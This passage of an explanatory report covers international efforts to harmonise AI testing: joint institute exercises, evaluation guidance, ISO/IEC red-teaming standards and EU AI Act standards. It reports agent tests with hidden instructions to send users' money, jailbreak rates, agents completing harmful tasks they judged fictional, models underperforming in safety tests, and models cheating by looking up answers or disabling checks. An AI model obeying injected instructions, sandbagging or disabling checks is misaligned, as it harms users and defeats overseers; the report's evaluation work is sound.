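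The second test set, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and wrote and refined detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and no examples. Debugging could not close this gap because none of the teams had made a mistake. The teams found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompting strategies than to pick one.

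Only the American team ran the third set, which covers fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but every worked example was in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Native speakers could have written better examples, and the next exercise involved native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the members first presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third AI model classified each response as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language then judged the same responses, and their judgement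 overrode the model's where the two differed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable responses 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to them only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

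The AI judge was a large source of error. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. The Japanese figure was larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The judge most often erred on responses that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail in effect encouraged the user to go ahead.

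The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but its human markers judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use therefore no longer worked, because the requests were not malicious in Canada. Countries that share prompts may need separate marking schemes if their laws differ.

### Agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The Network published the results in July 2025. The United States had helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the one on languages, although the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise used an American version of one of its test sets.

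Singapore led the joint testing on fraud and data leaks. Some tasks were openly harmful. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group could cause harm if done carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was sent.

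*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the larger model and 23 per cent for the smaller one. These are lower than the chat scores in the previous exercise, but they do not measure safety alone. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the careless-handling tasks, if it could not use the tools. Such execution failures occurred in about 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English. The testers caused some of them, because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task.

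Marking agents' work was harder than marking chat responses. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. If an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, while a judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

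Britain led the cybersecurity part, which was closer to a controlled experiment. Two open models, labelled E and F, attempted 79 puzzles from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In each puzzle, they had to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. Each model had ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

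| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Test set | Model E solved about 68 per cent of Intercode and 10 per cent of Cybench |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Randomness of output ("temperature"), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average on Intercode fell by 39 per cent; model F changed little |
| Removal of one tool | A slight fall, as the agents found ways round it |
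| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |

Model E ran out of tokens in 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model was repeating itself. A more capable model might have used the extra tokens well. The success rates also understated the effect of losing a tool. Without its Python tool, model F used about 120 times as many tokens on Intercode, so its score could have fallen sharply under a tight limit.

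The transcripts revealed errors that were not visible in the scores. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. Another puzzle required a file that an ordinary browser could download but the test machine could not, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of model E's. Some of these puzzles could be solved another way, so the faults do not explain every failure. But two institutes with the same model and puzzles could get different scores because one had a better internet connection.

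### One set of results, several scores

Suppose laboratories in Ottawa, Berlin and Singapore give the model Heron the same 100 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Heron solves 40 puzzles on every attempt, solves another 30 on three of the ten attempts, and never solves the other 30.

Ottawa reports the average success rate, which is 49 per cent. Berlin counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded and reports 70 per cent. Berlin's figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and Ottawa's to a company that needs the right answer first time. The choice matters in practice because about half of the Intercode puzzles in the joint exercise were solved in some attempts but not others.

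Singapore reports the average, as Ottawa does, but allows only 200,000 tokens per attempt. If a third of Heron's successful attempts need more than that, its score drops to about 33 per cent. If Singapore also withholds the Python tool, Heron might manage without it but use more tokens, and even more attempts would hit the limit.

A program can check the answers to these puzzles, so the choice of grader doesn't affect the results, but it does for written responses. Suppose human annotators find 21 unsafe responses among 100 from Heron, and an AI judge misses a third of them because they open with a warning. The judge will report 14. A government that blocks models with more than 15 per cent unsafe responses would then allow Heron if it used the judge's figure, but block it if it used the annotators' figure.

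### The first guidance

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and issued their first written guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators (testers who did not build the model) and covers existing tests that a program or AI judge can mark. It excludes red-teaming, agents and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which the 2024 mission statement had given as an example of what the members might agree on. The guidance has no formal status, unlike the ISO/IEC 42119 standards on AI testing.

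Much of the Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that the US standards institute released for comment in early 2026. The Network adopted three test-design principles from it while it was still a draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The Network also refers readers to the draft for detail on defining objectives, matching tests to purposes, choosing settings and writing code. Its own contribution is mainly advice for outside testers, especially on elicitation, which the draft calls "performance optimisation". NIST observed that the Network's emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Evaluators in other countries who follow the guidance will therefore largely be following a US document.

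The evaluator first writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure. "Ability to find known types of flaw in web software" can be tested, whereas "cyber risk" is too vague. The evaluator then surveys public benchmarks and inspects some questions by hand. A benchmark is little use if the best models all score near the maximum, or if its answers may have been in their training data. A human baseline also helps, since 10 per cent may be a good score on a test where experts score 5 per cent.

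Scoring must be the same for every model, but evaluators may adapt the prompts to each one. A team that tries fifty prompts on the same questions will end up with the prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The Network's guidance recommends separate question sets to guard against this, but they make the reported score less precise because it is based on fewer questions. With 500 questions, Heron's testers might use 5 for first experiments, 370 for tuning and 125 for the reported score. A score of 62 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way on 500 questions and more than 8 on 125. Testers with very large question sets can tune on a smaller portion.

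Evaluators should record every setting that might affect the score, including which company hosts the model and whether the model's safeguards were on. The same model can perform differently on two hosts, for instance because one stores the model's weights at lower precision to save money. If an AI model grades the results, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

The remaining steps concern logging and debugging. Testers start with small runs, keep full transcripts from both the model and the judge, and label practice runs to distinguish them from final ones. They read the transcripts, especially the failures. Models sometimes cheat by looking up the answers online or disabling a check that their code fails. Testers also have reason to investigate if their score differs greatly from the one the developer published.

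Two laboratories could follow all of this guidance and still publish different scores for Heron, because it standardises record-keeping more than test settings. But a reader with both records could see where the difference came from, which in the pilot took weekly meetings and an exchange of code. The guidance therefore makes foreign results easier to understand, but it does much less to justify a regulator accepting them in place of its own tests, because nobody checks whether evaluators have followed it.

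### Where members have set out their own positions

After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI listed eight points of consensus and five open questions. Individual members have since published answers to some of the questions.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to test whole systems as well as the models inside them. A bank's chatbot consists of a model plus the bank's documents, filters and tools, and a typical failure might be inventing a refund policy. The institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing through the same access that customers have, with realistic tools and memory. For pass marks, it suggests that evaluators name some failures as unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or a human.

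This is good advice for the bank, but it makes international comparison harder. A test's score becomes less useful for judging a hospital's chatbot as the test is fitted more closely to a bank's. The Singaporean institute itself lists comparability as an unsolved problem. Model tests also remain necessary for the most serious misuse, because an attacker can choose which system to build around a model.

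Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be open about their methods, declare conflicts of interest and give a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The paper also recommends sharing details of successful jailbreaks with developers and trusted governments but not with the public.

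The Canadian authors also propose keeping a large part of each test set secret so that developers cannot train on it, and they see the Network's members as suitable custodians. Outsiders could not then repeat the test, so other countries would have to trust the institute that holds the questions, much as they trust an accredited laboratory.

According to UK AISI's summary of advice from France's institute, INESIA, evaluators who are short of money, time or expertise should first ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change it. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described a similar scheme in 2024. Automated tests took one to two weeks, including the report, and worrying results led to expert red-teaming that could take several more. The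 institute did not know how often the automated tests would miss a danger that red-teaming would have caught. Because testing stops if the first stage finds nothing, the approach depends on how reliably the light tests detect dangers.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In 2024 the British institute treated deliberate failure in tests as a future possibility. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), that month's International AI Safety Report pointed to evidence that some models were beginning to underperform during safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists checking for such underperformance as good practice for developers, along with checking that a low score does not simply reflect refusals.

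In the agent exercise, an agent asked to invent an identity and submit an application for a US Social Security number did so, and added that the exercise involved a fictional character and that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for the larger model and five for the smaller, out of 156 tasks each. These agents may have done something harmful because they treated the situation as unreal, in which case the test made them look more dangerous than they would be in use. A model that behaves well because it detects a test looks safer than it would be in use. Because recognising a test can bias the score in either direction, testers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

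More realistic tests would give fewer clues. One simulated tool in the exercise imitated the search function of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but did not accept GitHub's usual search commands. Fixing such flaws takes a lot of work. Full realism would also require connecting agents to real services, and the institutes had used simulated tools to avoid doing that.

Under the July 2026 guidance, evaluators should report any case in which a model mentions that it is being tested, and discuss how this might affect the result. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this remains an open research problem. Harmonisation could make a common test easier to recognise than others, because if ten institutes adopt the same questions and simulated tools, developers' training data will contain more descriptions of them.

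## ISO/IEC standards for AI testing and red-teaming

Developing common tests through ISO and IEC is slower than through the Network, but the two organisations have wider membership and more authority. The United States and China both send experts to SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI standards. Lawmakers and large buyers often refer to ISO/IEC documents in laws and contracts. SC 42 is now writing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, with one part on red-teaming.

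### From proposal to publication

Countries rather than companies vote on ISO standards, each through one national body, such as ANSI in the United States or DIN in Germany. The national bodies that commit to a committee's work are its participating members.

According to ISO, a majority of the participating members must approve a proposed project, and at least five must nominate experts to do the work. These experts form a working group and write drafts until they are satisfied. ISO expects them to act as independent specialists, not national delegates, though many work for companies that the document will affect. The draft then goes to the committee, whose members comment on it until they reach consensus, although Standards Norway (2024) lists this stage as optional. Members can reach consensus without unanimity, as long as no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point.

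A full international standard then goes to all ISO members for a three-month vote on the draft and a two-month vote on the final text. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. The second condition is usually stricter. If 30 participating members vote, 22 for and 8 against, the draft fails despite 73 per cent support, because 27 per cent of the votes are negative. Drafters therefore have good reason to leave out anything that a sizeable minority dislikes.

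The three votes, including the one on the proposal, take eight months in total, and the whole process typically takes about three years. Under their procedural rules, ISO/IEC (2026) automatically cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend trying out a draft method does not count towards the limit. That exemption could be useful for AI, because trials could help a committee find gaps in a draft. The Network's institutes did not discover that they were extracting answers differently until they ran the same test.

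All four of the 42119 parts discussed below are technical specifications, which are used for subjects that are still developing or on which members cannot yet agree a full standard. A specification needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and it does not go to the three-month vote among all ISO members. The vote on Part 2 lasted eight weeks, from 9 June to 4 August (ISO/IEC, 2025). Like a standard, a specification can contain requirements, but the committee has to review it after three years instead of five, and it is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement.

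### The 42119 series

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of AI testing | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, February 2026; still a draft in August |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Accepted in April 2025; still at the drafting stage in August 2026 |
| 8 | Assessment of systems that generate text | At the drafting stage in June 2026 |

Part 2 adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. ISO/IEC (2025) tell testers to identify a system's risks first and then choose tests to match. For example, a hospital might buy a model trained on scans from one make of machine and later switch to another make. The new scans may look slightly different, and the model may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A tester who had listed this risk would check the variety of the training data and try the model on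 scans from other machines.

Part 3 covers ways of examining a system that complement testing. They include formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has some property, and simulation, which is mainly for machines such as self-driving cars. They also include "evaluation", which the draft treats as separate from testing. The institutes in the Network use that word to mean testing, so SC 42 has added another meaning to a term that already had several.

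Part 3 has also taken a long time. ISO/IEC (2022) registered the project in November under another number, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO/IEC (2025) put a final draft to the vote from 18 July to 12 September and sent it back to the committee on 30 October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft on 6 February, but in August, 45 months after the project was registered, it still offered Part 3 only as a draft. The project avoided automatic cancellation because the first final draft reached the approval stage after 32 months.

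The red-teaming document, Part 7, is at a much earlier stage. ISO/IEC (2025) registered it on 15 April, and its scope covers all types of AI system. It will define terms and explain how to choose the risks to investigate, the aims and the lines of attack. It will also cover how to plan and run the exercise, report the findings, and fit red-teaming into the rest of a system's development. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025) assigns the work to a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee on software engineering. In August 2026 DIN still listed Part 7 as an approved work item, the first status after members accept a project. Under the 36-month rule, the group has until April 2028 to produce a final draft.

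Part 8 covers systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots, and Singapore is its main sponsor. The project was already under way in January 2026, when the Swiss testing company SGS listed it as under development in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). SC 42 held its 17th plenary meeting in Singapore from 20 to 24 April, with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts expected. On the opening day, IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) nonetheless presented Part 8 as a newly proposed standard, and the first of its kind for generative AI. In June ISO still had it at the same early stage as Part 7.

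Singapore wants Part 8 to build on methods it has developed, including its AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models. It also helped to lead two of the Network's joint exercises. The proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, cites the first two exercises as examples of good practice. The institutes' informal experiments are therefore feeding into a formal standard, and many of the same people are probably involved in both.

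The proposal for Part 8 limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts. This leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. The proposal also rules out numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. Part 8 will describe what a good assessment should achieve, and testers will decide how much testing that takes.

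MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is also helping to write Part 8. It reports that Parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples, and its work on Part 8 concerns what makes a benchmark useful. MLCommons has more practical experience of this than most national delegations, but it also has an interest in the outcome, because a definition that fits its own benchmarks would help them spread.

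### Why red-teaming is hard to standardise

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a forbidden response. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that this rate describes only one session, may not be reproducible, and is misleading as a comparison between different applications. A bank's chatbot might refuse every question about explosives and still disclose another customer's balance.

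Some of the difficulty is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt to make the model Heron write ransomware succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
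| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

Suppose p is 1 per cent for every harmful request on a list. A laboratory in Berlin tries each request once on Heron and reports that 1 per cent succeeded. A laboratory in Singapore tries each request 100 times on the same model, counts it as a success if any attempt works, and reports 63 per cent. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, and a reader can see that the results agree if both reports give the number of attempts per request.

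A test in which no attempt succeeds is also hard to interpret. If p is 1 per cent, a team that makes 100 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no success. If p is 3 per cent, that chance is still about 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.1 per cent, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even 0.1 per cent may not be low enough, because a criminal whose program makes 1,000 attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of getting the ransomware.

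The stopping rule also affects the reported success rate. Many red teams stop once they have broken a safeguard, since their job is to find the flaw so that the company can fix it. If a team does this every time and reports one success divided by the number of attempts, its reported rates will average about 4.7 per cent when p is really 1 per cent, because lucky early successes push the average up. A team that decides in advance to make 500 attempts and completes them all avoids this bias.

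The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose that in one version of Heron, every prompt on a list of 100 works 1 per cent of the time, while in another, one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent in both. But an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of breaking the first version and a 1 per cent chance of breaking the second. An attacker who tries each prompt once is certain to break the second. Human attackers also learn from failed attempts, so p tends to rise during a session.

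Red-teaming results also depend on the attackers' skill, a form of the elicitation problem that the institutes met in their joint tests. If an expert succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and a novice in 0.5 per cent, then after 20 attempts the expert has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success and the novice about 10 per cent. Job titles are a poor guide to this skill, because someone with twenty years in network security may never have tried to get past a language model's refusal. A standard could have each team first attack a reference model with known weaknesses, so that readers can judge the team's skill. The reference model would need regular replacement, because its weaknesses would soon become public.

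The value of p also depends on the testers' access. A team might attack the bare model with the filters off, which better shows what could happen if someone stole Heron. Or it might attack through the public website with the filters running, which is closer to ordinary misuse. On the website, the company may also limit k by closing the accounts of people who keep asking for ransomware. If it closes an account after ten attempts, the chance of success at p = 1 per cent is about 10 per cent per account, and the risk depends on how easily an attacker can open another.

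Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. Heron might write working ransomware, a program with one essential piece missing, or a general description of how ransomware works. If a strict marker would put p at 1 per cent and a lenient one at 3 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent under the strict marker and 95 per cent under the lenient one. *What is 'red teaming' and how can it lead to safer AI?* (Rathi and Nanaiah, 2025) therefore advises companies to define the harms and set measurable thresholds before the attacks begin.

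A comparable report would have to give, for each type of harm:

- the number of attempts and successes, including how many attempts were repeats of the same prompt
- the stopping rule, and whether the team chose it in advance
- the team's experience, hours and tools
- the exact version of the system, and which safeguards were on
- the definition of success, and who or what applied it

Few published results come close to this. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* discusses press reports that covert testers got workable plans for terrorist attacks from Claude and ChatGPT. The reports did not give the prompts or the criteria, identify who had judged the plans workable, or mention whether anyone had repeated the tests. Some of this information has to stay confidential, since a prompt that works is dangerous, but publishing the number of attempts would not help anyone build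 a weapon.

Part 8 reasonably sets no minimum number of prompts. A hundred may be plenty for a shop's chatbot and far too few for a model that could help with a biological weapon, and companies would be tempted to stop at any fixed number. It would be much worse if Part 8 also didn't require testers to report how many prompts they used. The proposal promises best practices for documentation but doesn't specify whether they will be requirements.

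### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers management rather than testing. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, breaks the standard down into 65 items, beginning with understanding the organisation's situation and identifying who has an interest in its AI and what they require. Other items concern risk assessment, records and internal audits.

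A company can get a certificate by having an outside auditor check its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. ITWeb's *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026) describes a typical case, in which SanCert assessed and certified a South African cyber-defence firm. Auditors interview staff and sample records, but they do not attack the company's models or measure how often the models give harmful answers.

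Heron's developer could therefore be certified under 42001 even if one in five attacks on Heron succeeds. The auditor would check that the company assesses the risk of misuse, makes someone responsible for it, and acts on what it finds. If the company's own procedure requires red-teaming before each release, the auditor can also check that it took place. But the company writes that procedure and sets the acceptable failure rate, so 42001 is, in the terms used earlier, a process requirement with no threshold.

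Some companies sell the certificate as more than this. In *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, the Malaysian technology group Aventra promises that its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass" months-long supplier reviews. A client could reasonably skip asking whether Aventra has an AI policy, but it would still need to find out whether the particular product works safely on the client's own data. The EU's AI Act regulates products, whereas 42001 centres on the organisation's objectives, so the EU decided to write its own quality management standard.

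Certification has one advantage over the testing standards, because the accreditation bodies' recognition arrangements already allow certificates to be accepted in other countries. Singapore runs an accreditation programme for 42001. No comparable system exists for red teams, partly because there is no published standard to accredit them against. SGS describes the two series as complementary, with 42001 covering governance and 42119 covering the tests. MLCommons is also working on ISO/IEC 42003, which will advise companies on putting 42001 into practice, and wants it to show how to use benchmarks throughout a system's life. That would link certification more closely to test results, but the guidance would not be binding.

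### The crosswalks between NIST and Singapore

Singapore took a lighter approach with the United States in the crosswalk of October 2023, which matches AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, in four groups called govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation evaluates a system's fairness and documents the results. AI Verify groups its requirements under eleven principles, including fairness, and combines questions about a company's procedures with software tests. A Singaporean company that has done AI Verify's fairness checks can use the crosswalk to show an American customer which part of NIST's framework those checks address.

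A result from Singapore's AI Verify can count as evidence for NIST's fairness outcome, because NIST's framework does not prescribe a particular fairness test. However, an American company that has evaluated fairness another way may have met NIST's outcome and still have to run Singapore's test.

The writer of a crosswalk also has to decide how close a match must be. Saxton's page, a crosswalk between 42001 and Saxton's own set of controls, classes 48 of the 65 items as fully matched and 17 as partly matched. For instance, 42001 requires an organisation to understand the context in which it uses AI. Saxton's controls require a strategy and monitoring of outside developments, but not an explicit analysis of that context, so the match is partial. A company that treated partial matches as full ones would have gaps in about a quarter of the standard. Every crosswalk also goes out of date when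 either of the documents it compares changes.

Part 8 would align Singapore's testing with other countries' more closely than a crosswalk can, because testers in many countries would work from the same text. But it partly overlaps with NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2. American experts on SC 42 can try to keep the two documents consistent, which would avoid the need for another crosswalk.

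### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint is slowness, and Part 3 supports it. SC 42 accepted the project before chatbots reached the general public and was still working on it when companies were deploying AI agents in large numbers. However, the Network, a much smaller and less formal group, also took twenty months from its launch to publish its first guidance. The subject is hard, and procedure explains only part of the delay. How much the delay matters also depends on a document's content. A catalogue of jailbreaks would be out of date before the vote, but a rule that testers report the number of attempts would be just as useful in ten years. SC 42 should publish such rules early and leave the techniques to documents that are easier to revise.

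Critics also object to the price. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 2. To follow it fully, a tester also needs two volumes of the software-testing series, because Part 2 includes some of their content in its requirements. ISO and its national members depend on sales to pay for their work. The price is trivial for a frontier developer, but it matters more to a student, a journalist or a regulator in a poor country who wants to check a company's claim to have followed the standard. The Network and NIST publish their guidance for free.

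The charge that industry dominates is harder to assess. SGS sells certification against 42001 and testing based on 42119, so it benefits from both standards. Companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, and few charities or universities can. But national bodies cast the votes, and a government with a clear aim can have considerable influence, as Singapore has shown. Non-profit organisations can join as liaisons, and ISO/IEC rules require a committee to treat a committee-level liaison's comments like those of a national body. However, liaisons cannot vote, and two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree to admit them. Developers also know things about testing their models that nobody else does, so a committee without them would probably write a worse standard. Industry's most likely effect is on what the documents omit. Companies seldom want fixed numbers, and neither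 Part 8's proposal nor 42001 contains a pass mark.

The most serious criticism is that the series offers little help in assessing the dangers of frontier models. Part 2 has sections on data quality and model performance but none on dangerous capabilities or on models that recognise when they are being tested. The annexes to Part 3's draft cover calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), explanations and benchmarking. Part 8's proposal lists false statements, toxicity, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data as risks. These are the main worries of a bank or hospital that uses a chatbot, and such organisations far outnumber frontier developers. Standards for these organisations and for frontier developers can coexist, but the published text would give little help to a government that wanted to know whether a frontier model could help someone make a virus.

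Part 7 could fill some of this gap, since its scope covers all AI systems and any kind of attack. To do so, it would have to address attacks on agents and tests whose details are too dangerous to publish. It is uncertain whether 35 national bodies can agree on those subjects. Even the institutes, which have more experience with them, left red-teaming and agents out of their first guidance.

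## European standards under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC standard has no legal force of its own. The EU has a procedure that can give standards legal effect, which it is using for the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must achieve results such as "appropriate" accuracy, but the Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

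A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but companies that do so gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

### From request to presumption

The process starts with a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its request for AI standards covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Red-teaming is not a separate area.

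The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three organisations that can write such standards. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through national standards bodies, as in SC 42. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission listed seven of its officials as observers on the committee. These officials explain the Act and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards or vote.

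Once JTC 21 has finished a draft, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies formally vote on it. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act. Under its checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the standard has legal effect only from that point.

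Suppose the company behind Heron uses the model to build Heron Hire, a tool that ranks job applications, and sells it in Germany. If the company has followed a cited standard on quality management, a German inspector who doubts its procedures has to show where they fall short of the Act. Without the standard, the company would have to explain how its procedures meet each requirement.

The presumption of conformity matters more to makers of face recognition and other biometric systems. They can generally assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

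The presumption of conformity covers only the articles of the Act listed in the standard's annex, and an authority can rebut it. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

### A missed deadline and a shortcut

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a Commission timeline. The Act became law only in summer 2024, so for the first year the experts were writing technical detail for a text that politicians were still changing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 missed the deadline, and the Commission issued a new request to match the final Act.

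CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft approved at the enquiry could skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

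Some of the drafters objected to the October decision because they feared it would weaken consensus. Suppose the Dutch standards body supports a draft at the enquiry but wants a clause on bias corrected. Normally it could vote against the final text if the clause was still wrong. Under the October decision, JTC 21 would deal with the comment in the next edition, and companies could use the uncorrected clause in the meantime, perhaps with a presumption of conformity. The small drafting group also reduces the influence of the working groups, which receive its drafts "for information and final comments" instead of writing them.

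CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and point out that every draft still goes through an open enquiry. This reasonably addresses concerns about openness, since outsiders comment during the enquiry, not the formal vote. It addresses concerns about quality less well, because nobody knows how long the next edition will take.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

The delay also changed the law. The Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems two or three years to prepare, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains, and most of their duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only when standards and other support were available, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The proposal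 set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates.

Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Stand-alone systems such as Heron Hire now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The change is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old starting date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. The introduction to the Council of the European Union's text (2026) refers to the late standards.

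The postponement spares companies from guessing what "appropriate" accuracy means, which is hardest for small firms without specialist lawyers. However, job applicants and others whom the duties protect must wait about 16 months longer. Fixed dates have one advantage over the Commission's plan, under which companies whose employees sit on JTC 21 could have influenced when their own duties began.

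### What EN 18286 demands

EN 18286:2026 covers the provider's quality management system, the policies and procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October. It was the first standard for the Act to reach either stage.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that the standard "changes everything". The requirements are more ordinary than that. In the version that went to public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the provider begins with a strategy for compliance. For each essential requirement of the Act, it can rely on:

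- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited
- "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself
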